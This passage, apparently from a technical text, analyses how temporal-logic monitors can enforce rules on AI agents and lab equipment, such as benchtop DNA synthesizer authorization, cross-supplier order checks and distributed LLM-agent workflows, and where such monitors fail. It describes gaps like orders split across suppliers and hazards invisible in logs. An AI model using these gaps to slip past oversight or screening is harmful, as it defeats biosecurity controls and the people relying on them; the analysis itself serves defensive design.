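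Both door rules are needed, because the first alone would allow the door to close on an arm that had entered correctly. The last two rows describe guards on real laboratory agents discussed earlier: the switch on the chemical-analysis instrument used by Liu and colleagues, and the approval step in *From Prompts to Protocols*.

RABIT (Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool), presented by Wattoo and colleagues at the University of British Columbia in 2024, applies rules like the door rule to robot arms in automated laboratories. It intercepts each command before a device executes it, checks it against the current state of the equipment and stops it if it would break a rule. RABIT is meant to catch programming mistakes, which, like an agent's mistakes, can send an arm into a closed glass door.

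Purchasing rules can usually rely on the log, because a shipment it records has normally left the building. In a laboratory, people can change the state of equipment without the log recording it. If the log records that the door opened at step 3 and a technician then pushes it shut by hand, a monitor that relies on the log still treats the door as open. The table therefore uses the sensor's reading for *open*. For the arm's position, it uses the record of entries and exits, which is acceptable only if nobody can move the arm by hand. A position sensor is safer where people and robots share equipment.

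Some interlocks need calculations that a sensor can't provide. To block every movement that would hit something, an interlock needs a labelling function that simulates the arm's path. The temporal part of the rule is then only "never move when the simulation predicts a collision".

None of these rules restricts what the laboratory makes, which matters for AutoDNA, the agent-run laboratory in Shanghai. Turner notes that AutoDNA's demonstrations included optimizing DNA synthesis, and that such laboratories can reduce the practical expertise their users need. The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks has questioned whether AutoDNA has enough human oversight. Door interlocks would protect its equipment without affecting which sequences it produces. NSTM-6's rule for benchtop machines is also an interlock, but its condition concerns the product. The policy applies only in the United States, so it does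 not cover AutoDNA.

### The benchtop rule from formula to refusal

According to NTI, the 2024 framework already covered sales of benchtop machines, and the new policy goes further by requiring the machine itself to refuse a job that no verified screener has authorized. The formula in the table, G(*run* → O *authorize*), captures this for a job that never changes. In practice, a user or an agent may edit the sequence after the screener has authorized it. The edited job is one that no screener has seen, so the old authorization should not count for it. The formula becomes

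G(*run* → (¬*edit* S *authorize*))

In words, the machine runs a job only if a verified screener has authorized it and nobody has edited it since. An equivalent forward-looking version, with one event per step, is

(¬*run* W *authorize*) ∧ G(*edit* → (¬*run* W *authorize*))

The rule combines two of the templates. The part before ∧ is the precedence rule "no run until authorized", and the part after it is "no run after an edit unless authorized again".

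The automaton has to track whether the current version of the job has an authorization, which takes one bit. In the state *locked*, the current version has no authorization, and in *ready* it has one. A third state, *broken*, means that the machine has run an unauthorized job. The automaton starts in *locked*, and the accepting states are *locked* and *ready*.

| State | authorize | edit | run |
|---|---|---|---|
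| locked | ready | locked | **broken** |
| ready | ready | locked | ready |
| broken | broken | broken | broken |

The table doesn't need a column for a screener's refusal, because only an authorization unlocks the machine. If screeners can withdraw an authorization, the withdrawal has the same effect as an edit.

Like the monitor at the order desk, the machine blocks any step that would lead to *broken*. The next table shows one trace it allows and one it stops partway.

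| Step | Allowed trace | State afterwards | Refused trace | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | authorize | ready | authorize | ready |
| 2 | edit | locked | edit | locked |
| 3 | authorize | ready | *run* proposed and refused | locked |
| 4 | run | ready | – | – |

A filter that only checked whether the job had ever received an authorization would have allowed the run that the machine refused. After the refusal, the trace of completed events is "authorize, edit", which satisfies the formula. The machine should log the attempt under a separate name, such as *refused*. If it logged the attempt as *run*, an auditor who replayed the trace would find a violation that never happened.

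Like the order desk's automaton, this one is already a complete shield, because the machine can always leave a job unstarted.

The phrase "authorized job" doesn't specify how many runs one authorization covers. The table assumes that it covers any number of runs of the same sequence. If each run should need its own authorization, the entry for *run* in *ready* changes from *ready* to *locked*, and the rule becomes as strict as the European licence check.

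The rule also behaves well when messages get lost. If the network fails, no authorization arrives and the machine stays locked. A rule of the form "never run after a flag" would have the opposite weakness, since a lost flag would leave the machine free to run. But the machine can't do useful work offline under the strict formula unless the authorization arrived beforehand. NSTM-6 allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. In the formula, this exception is one more alternative:

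G(*run* → ((¬*edit* S *authorize*) ∨ *offline-permitted*))

*Offline-permitted* must require more than a lost connection, because otherwise anyone could unlock the machine by unplugging a cable.

False authorizations are the most dangerous labelling error here, as false screenings were at the order desk. To guard against them, the screener can digitally sign each authorization together with a code computed from the exact sequence. The machine then counts a message as *authorize* only if the signature is valid and the code matches the job in its memory. The same check detects edits, because a changed sequence produces a different code. According to a summary by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), the old framework already required makers of benchtop machines to take steps to ensure cybersecurity.

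### Why these rules translate

The rules that fit the templates best concern events that already have names and leave records, such as a shipment, a licence check or the start of a machine job. Software can read most of these from a tool call or a database. Where the law uses a vaguer term, such as "suspicious" in the EU regulation, the term appears only in the rule's condition. The action the monitor blocks, or the report it checks for, is still a definite event.

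The relevant events must also reach the monitor as one sequence, which is harder when several organisations are involved. CITI Program explains that providers, manufacturers and third-party vendors may meet the requirements for Adherent Suppliers individually or jointly. Suppose a reseller verifies the customer and the manufacturer ships the order. Each company's log then contains only its own event, *verify* or *ship*, so a monitor at the manufacturer would block a legitimate order until the reseller passed the verification on. The benchtop rule avoids most of this difficulty because the machine receives the screener's whole contribution as one message.

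Enforcing a prohibition also requires a point at which the forbidden step can be blocked. NSTM-6 creates one in new benchtop machines, but Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out, in the report by 王, that many older machines are already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back older machines but does not require them to. The same formula would apply to an older machine, and an auditor could check it against any records the machine keeps. But if the machine cannot block a job, the auditor would learn of an unauthorized one only after it had run.

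Finally, the monitor can rely on existing definitions of what counts as hazardous. The EU regulation lists its chemicals in annexes. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for determining them, and the policy sets the length at which screening becomes compulsory. Because the monitor needs only the result, and none of the underlying biology or chemistry, a three-state automaton can enforce the benchtop rule. This also makes the quality of the screeners very important. NIST is supposed to test it by red-teaming, which means attacking the screeners and suppliers to find their weaknesses. Its duties under the policy depend on available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford warns that it has a lot to do in a short time without knowing whether the money will come.

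## Hazardous workflows the templates cannot state or cannot see

The benchtop rule works because the machine receives every relevant event and can block the last one. But many rules on hazardous work fall outside the templates for one of three reasons.

| Problem | Definition | Test case |
|---|---|---|
| The logic is too weak | A complete log settles whether the agent broke the rule, but ordinary LTL has no formula for it | Never ship more units than a reviewer has approved |
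| Nobody sees the whole trace | The events settle the matter, but they are in separate logs | One supplier flags a customer, and another ships to the same customer |
| No event carries the hazard | Two runs can have identical logs although only one of them leads to harm | Two customers place the same order, and only one plans to misuse it |

A more expressive logic solves only the first problem. Solving the second requires people to share information, and solving the third requires a judgement that the log doesn't contain.

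### Rules about the same order or the same person

The order desk handled one order, so *flag* and *ship* always referred to it. With two orders in one trace, G(*flag* → N G ¬*ship*) is too strict, because a flag on either order bans shipments of both. If the number of orders is fixed, the designer can give each order its own propositions and repeat the rule. For an unlimited number, the formula needs a variable:

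∀*x* G(*flag*(*x*) → N G ¬*ship*(*x*))

This formula is in *first-order LTL*, which adds variables and the quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"). Its monitor can run a separate copy of the small automaton for each order, which is why the synthesis rules could give every order its own trace. The monitor's memory grows with the number of flagged orders because this ban never expires. This is rarely a practical problem, since a million 8-byte order numbers take up 8 megabytes.

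One trace per order is not enough if the rule compares people or things within the trace. For example, "an order ships only after two different people have approved it" becomes

∀*x* G(*ship*(*x*) → ∃*y* ∃*z* (*y* ≠ *z* ∧ O *approve*(*y*, *x*) ∧ O *approve*(*z*, *x*)))

With a plain proposition *approve*, the monitor could not distinguish two reviewers from one reviewer who clicked twice.

Checking this condition when the agent proposes a shipment takes an ordinary database query. Detecting contradictions in the rules in advance is much harder. A program can always decide whether a set of propositional LTL rules contains a contradiction, but no algorithm can do this for every first-order formula, so an operator might deploy rules that together block every order and find out only when the orders stop. If the lists of customers, orders and reviewers are finite and known in advance, the formula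 reduces to a long propositional one, which a program can check for contradictions.

### Totals

Some laws impose a duty based on a cumulative total instead of a single purchase. Suppose a customer needs a licence to buy more than *N* units of a regulated product in a calendar year. An automaton can track this with one state for each total from 0 to *N*, plus a state for a breach. Ordinary LTL can also express this limit by forbidding a chain of *N* + 1 unit sales, in the same way as "never A, then B, then C", but the formula is hard to read when *N* is large.

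The number of states the automaton needs depends more on how the period is defined than on the size of *N*. A limit of 10 units per calendar year takes 12 states. For a limit of 10 units in any 365 days, the automaton also has to track the day the customer bought each unit, because each purchase drops out of the total 365 days later. It needs a state for each of the about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ ways to distribute up to 10 units over 365 days, whereas an ordinary program only needs to store up to ten dates.

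No finite automaton can compare two totals that may grow without limit. The rule "never ship more units than a reviewer has approved" is an example. Suppose an automaton with *k* states could check it:

1. Consider the *k* + 1 traces that contain 0, 1, 2, … up to *k* approvals and nothing else.
2. There are more traces than states, so two of them, with *i* and *j* approvals and *i* < *j*, end in the same state.
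3. Now add *j* shipments to both. The trace with *j* approvals complies, and the trace with *i* approvals does not.
4. The automaton was in the same state before the shipments, so it gives both traces the same verdict. One verdict is wrong.

A program can enforce this rule with a single counter, which goes up with each approval and down with each shipment. The rule is still a safety property, and the monitor can refuse the shipment that would take the counter below zero. But the designer has no algorithm that can decide for all rules of this kind whether they conflict, because Marvin Minsky proved that a machine with two counters can carry out any computation if it can raise them, lower them and test them for zero.

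### Deadlines on the clock and the calendar

Ron Koymans introduced *metric temporal logic* (MTL) in 1990. It adds time limits to the temporal operators, so a 24-hour reporting duty becomes

G(*flag* → F₍₀,₂₄₎ *report*)

where the subscript gives the permitted delay in hours. The timer event *late* had the same effect for the European reporting rule, but it hid the length of the deadline in the labelling function. In MTL, a reviewer can see the deadline in the formula.

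How much the monitor has to store again depends on the rule's wording. If one report covers all open flags, it only has to store the time of the oldest unreported flag. If the rule demands a report exactly 24 hours after each flag, it has to store the time of every flag in the past day, and in continuous time that number has no limit. When exact delays are allowed in continuous time, there is also no algorithm that can decide for every MTL formula whether some infinite sequence satisfies it. The question becomes decidable if every interval has nonzero length, as in "between 23 and 24 hours", or if time advances in whole steps.

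MTL measures durations, but the length of a calendar deadline varies. If a flag on Friday calls for a report within three working days, the report is due by Wednesday, or by Thursday if Monday is a public holiday. No single number of hours is right in both cases, so the labelling function has to consult a calendar and produce the timer event itself.

### When the events are in different logs

Suppose the rule is "once any supplier has flagged a customer, no supplier ships to that customer". One supplier's log contains *flag*, and another's contains *screen* and *ship*. Each log complies by itself, but the merged trace breaks the rule. The second supplier's log would be the same if the first had never flagged the customer, so no program that reads only that log can tell whether the shipment broke the rule.

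Within one company, this is an engineering problem. A monitor that restarts with every session loses the flags set in earlier sessions, and if two agents have separate monitors, neither monitor records the other agent's purchases. The company can store the monitor's state by customer or order, in a service that all sessions and agents have to use. That service must handle requests one at a time, because otherwise two agents could both pass the check on a total before either purchase was added to it.

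Somebody has to arrange the sharing between companies, and experts see this as one of the gaps in NSTM-6, the new US policy on synthetic DNA. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but warns that a malicious customer could split an order among several suppliers so that none of them sees the whole. Esvelt also considers some of the key wording vague and expects the policy to create a lot of work for institutions' biosafety officers.

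NTI also observes that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and that a future administration can revise the policy because it is an executive one. NTI finds no mechanism for the policy's stated aim that implementation should encourage screening of all orders. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objects that the policy applies only in the United States and concentrates on synthetic DNA while leaving other routes open. She considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

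The national limit may matter less than it seems. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that requirements for access to the US market could lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening without a treaty, and points to parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Even if screening spread this way, that alone would not connect the suppliers' logs.

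A U.S. Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), addresses the logs directly. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced it on 29 January 2026, according to AIP's page of the same title. It would require the Secretary of Commerce to issue binding rules within a year. The rules would cover everyone who sells synthetic nucleic acids, or equipment for making them, to people in the United States, whether or not the buyer has federal funding. Companies that break the screening rules could owe up to $750,000 in damages, and individuals up to $500,000.

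The bill requires suppliers' screening protocols to include a privacy-preserving way to submit information about potentially concerning orders to a mechanism that detects orders split across suppliers. In temporal logic terms, this mechanism would be a monitor over a merged trace. Its labelling function would need to match two suppliers' records when they concern the same customer, without exposing either supplier's business.

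Under the bill, the Secretary or an independent organisation "may" maintain this mechanism. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening*, a post on the bill, concludes from that word that the whole detection system is legally optional. The bill's text supports much of this criticism, because suppliers "shall" have the ability to submit information, but no clause clearly obliges anyone to run the system that receives it.

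The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Congressional Activities* describes the bill's purpose as improving the security of nucleic acid synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce. It lists the bill as introduced on 31 August 2026 and referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills into one that covers all suppliers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines, and is aiming for early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so sponsors would have to introduce the combined version as a new bill.

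Shared records would also let investigators assemble the merged trace after the event, though by then it would be too late to block anything. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that on 3 June researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory record-keeping as well as mandatory screening.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write that their nonprofit, Sentinel Bio, plans to extend its work beyond DNA orders to contract research services, automated laboratories and physical biological materials. It also plans to work on ways to pass signs of misuse to law enforcement.

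### What each party can know

Even cooperating parties learn of events at different times. In *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, Bollig (2026) proposes a logic for making decisions under this condition.

Bollig's example is a team of coding agents. A test agent and a security agent check a proposed change, and a third agent, the committer, decides whether to merge it. The committer may merge only if the tests have passed with no later failure, the security scan has cleared the change with no later critical issue, and both results concern the version under consideration. Messages between the agents can arrive late or out of order.

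In this logic, an event is *visible* to an agent if it happened to that agent or if a chain of messages has carried news of it there. Past operators such as S ("since") work as before, but along one agent's own history. Two new expressions refer to other agents:

- @A(φ) is true if φ holds at the latest visible event of agent A. If no event of A is visible, it is false.
- @A.*x* is the value of the variable *x* at that event.

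The condition on the tests is

@TestRunner((*status* ≠ *failed* ∧ *status* ≠ *pending*) S *status* = *passed*)

and the requirement that the result concerns the right version is @TestRunner.*candidate* = *candidate*.

Suppose the tests pass and the committer is told. Another test then fails, but the message about the failure hasn't arrived when the committer decides. The condition is true, so the committer merges. A monitor with a central log ordered by sending time would block the merge, using information the committer didn't have.

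To evaluate the formulas, each agent counts the events it knows about from every other agent and stores the latest values of the relevant formulas and variables. It attaches all this to every message. The recipient compares the counts and keeps the newer information for each agent. Bollig proves that an agent's calculation always agrees with the definition of the formula, and has checked the core of the proof in the proof assistant Lean. The counts have no upper limit, so the monitor is not a finite automaton, although in practice the length of a run bounds the counts.

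The method adds little overhead for small teams. The code-review condition took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate test with a formula of 16 atomic conditions, the added data grew from 1.1 kilobytes with 2 agents to 17 kilobytes with 32. GPT-6 Astra also wrote six small workflows with such conditions from short descriptions. All six eventually worked, though in one the model first applied "since" to the wrong agent's history and corrected it after its own tests failed.

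For hazardous orders, the handling of missing information is the most important detail. Suppose a separate screener clears or flags each order, and the supplier considers two conditions for shipping:

- *No visible flag*: ¬@Screener(*true* S *flag*)
- *Visible clearance*: @Screener(¬*flag* S *clear*)

| What has reached the supplier | No visible flag | Visible clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ship | hold |
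| A clearance | ship | ship |
| A clearance, with a later flag still on its way | ship | ship |
| A clearance and a later flag | hold | hold |

The first row is a good reason to require a clearance, as the benchtop rule does with its authorization. Neither condition helps in the third row. The supplier can ask for a new clearance just before each shipment, which shortens the time a flag can go unnoticed but does not eliminate it.

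Bollig's method also assumes that the agents exchange messages and pass on the monitoring data honestly. Two competing suppliers who never communicate cannot see each other's activity, so they would still need something like the mechanism in S. 3741.

### Hazards that no event carries

Even if all the suppliers merged their logs and no message was ever late, two customers could place identical orders, pass the same identity check and give the same explanation when only one intends to misuse the product. Their traces are the same, so every monitor gives both the same verdict. This is the same argument made against the single-action filter, except that more memory doesn't help here, because the customers' intent was never in the log. A reward computed from the trace can't distinguish them either.

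The formula G(*ship* → *legitimate*) is easy to write, but deciding when *legitimate* is true is hard. S. 3741 would require suppliers to verify both the "identity and legitimacy" of customers. Suppliers can verify identity mostly from documents, but legitimacy depends on what the customer plans to do, and a person with valid documents and a real employer can still plan to do harm.

When a hazardous substitute is missing from the official list, the order still appears in the log, and a better labelling function could recognise it. But until somebody notices the hazard, *listed* is false and the monitor reports full compliance. S. 3741 would let officials add sequences to the list quickly and provisionally, and would have NIST develop models that predict what a sequence does. NTI also wants NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences.

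In *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, Tucholski (2026) argues that some of these problems come from the categories. Synthetic cells range from biochemical mixtures that cannot reproduce to systems with a genome, and rules that apply to particular sequences or organisms fit them poorly. Tucholski wants oversight to consider a system's properties, intended use and deployment context. A laboratory can measure at least some of the properties, but considering intended use raises the problem of the two identical orders again.

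Finally, a person can combine published information with information that isn't in the log. The hospital that must never publish both its coded diagnoses and the key to the codes can follow that rule and still reveal everyone's condition, if it publishes the diagnoses and a reader already has the key from an old leak. The hospital's log would show only the publication of the coded diagnoses, which looks harmless.

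In such cases a rule can still require a judgement and treat it as an event. For example, "No shipment until a reviewer has approved the stated purpose" is an ordinary precedence rule that a monitor can enforce. The rule guarantees only that a reviewer approved the purpose, so the protection it gives depends on the quality of the review.

### Rules that compare several runs

No single run can violate a secrecy requirement. Suppose a supplier does not want customers to learn whether it has flagged their order. Its program replies to each customer either today or tomorrow. The table shows three versions of the program.

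| Program | Reply if flagged | Reply if not flagged | Keeps the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tomorrow | tomorrow | yes |
| 2 | today | today | yes |
| 3 | tomorrow | today | no |

Each possible trace of program 3 is also a trace of program 1 or program 2. Any condition on single traces that permits the first two programs therefore permits the third, so no LTL formula or other condition of this kind can express the rule.

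Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term *hyperproperty* in 2008 for rules of this kind. A property is a set of traces, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, so whether a program satisfies it depends on all of the program's possible runs together. HyperLTL extends linear temporal logic with variables for whole traces. In HyperLTL, the supplier's rule requires the replies to be the same in any two traces π and π′ where the customer submits the same order form.

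Two runs are enough to show a violation here, so a monitor that keeps old traces can detect one. Even a long record without a violation doesn't prove that the program keeps the secret, because the revealing pair of runs may not have happened yet. If the program has finitely many states, an engineer can prove it in advance by comparing all possible runs. But no algorithm can decide for every HyperLTL formula whether it is satisfiable. A language model's replies also vary at random, so two different replies prove little, and a tester has to compare how often each reply occurs over many runs.

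### Is every prohibition just a finite list?

One could object that most of these limits are only limits of size. Every real agent stops eventually, and if a run has at most *H* steps with finitely many possible events at each step, there are finitely many traces. Any prohibition then amounts to a finite list of forbidden traces, which a finite automaton can check.

This is correct about the limits of the logic. Within 20 steps, the difference between approvals and shipments can't exceed 20, so a small automaton can compare the two totals. A formula is still much shorter than a list of traces. The order desk has about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ possible traces of up to 20 steps, too many for anyone to check one by one, while an automaton with three states is enough for the rule on flagged orders.

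The objection fails for the other problems. A list of forbidden merged traces does not help a supplier who sees only part of the trace. If an honest customer and a dishonest one produce the same trace, the list must either block both or allow both. For secrecy, the list would have to contain combinations of runs, and a monitor would need to see more than one run to use it.

A list of forbidden traces can exist mathematically without anyone knowing everything on it. Anyone can work out which traces "never ship a flagged order" forbids, but for "never carry out a sequence of steps that produces something dangerous", people can list only the dangers they have already recognised.

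Publishing a complete list of hazardous workflows can also be harmful, because it would double as a set of instructions. Monrad and colleagues include "strategic ambiguity" among their goals for DNA screening, meaning that public information should not let a malicious buyer easily work out which suppliers might accept an order. S. 3741 would require strong confidentiality standards in the system for updating its list of sequences, but leaves open whether the list itself would be public. If a list is secret, outsiders can't check it for mistakes and a customer can't easily contest a refusal. The European regulation on explosives precursors instead publishes its list of chemicals, because shops need to know which sales to check.

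The benchtop rule is a compromise in which the screener keeps the sensitive knowledge and sends the machine only a yes or no. But each answer reveals a little about what the screener looks for. The machine's monitor cannot determine whether the answers together reveal too much, because that depends on many runs.

### Questions for sorting a proposed rule

The following questions sort a proposed rule. They start with the problems that no logic can repair.

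1. *Could two runs produce the same complete log, across everyone involved, although only one of them breaks the rule?* If so, the rule does not fit. Its author can replace it with one that requires a recorded judgement, such as a reviewer's approval.
2. *Does a violation depend on what the program does in other runs?* If so, the rule needs an extension for hyperproperties, and an engineer should try to prove compliance before deployment.
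3. *Will one monitor receive all the relevant events in time to act?* If not, the rule does not fit until the parties share their events. A weaker rule about what each party knows may fit now.
4. *Does the rule compare people or items, compare totals that can grow without limit, or set a deadline in clock time?* If so, it fits with an extension: first-order LTL, a counter or metric temporal logic.
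5. *If none of these applies, can an engineer write the rule with the templates?* Most such rules fit. A few, such as a requirement for an even number of steps, need an automaton instead of a formula.

The next table applies the questions to six rules.

| Proposed rule | Deciding question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The machine runs only authorized jobs | 5 | fits |
| Two different people approve each order before it ships | 4 | fits with first-order LTL |
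| One seller keeps each customer's purchases in any 365 days below a legal limit | 4 | fits with a counter and a clock |
| All sellers together keep each customer's purchases below that limit | 3 | does not fit until the sellers share events |
| Replies do not reveal whether an order is flagged | 2 | fits with an extension for hyperproperties |
| Nobody supplies a customer who intends harm | 1 | does not fit |
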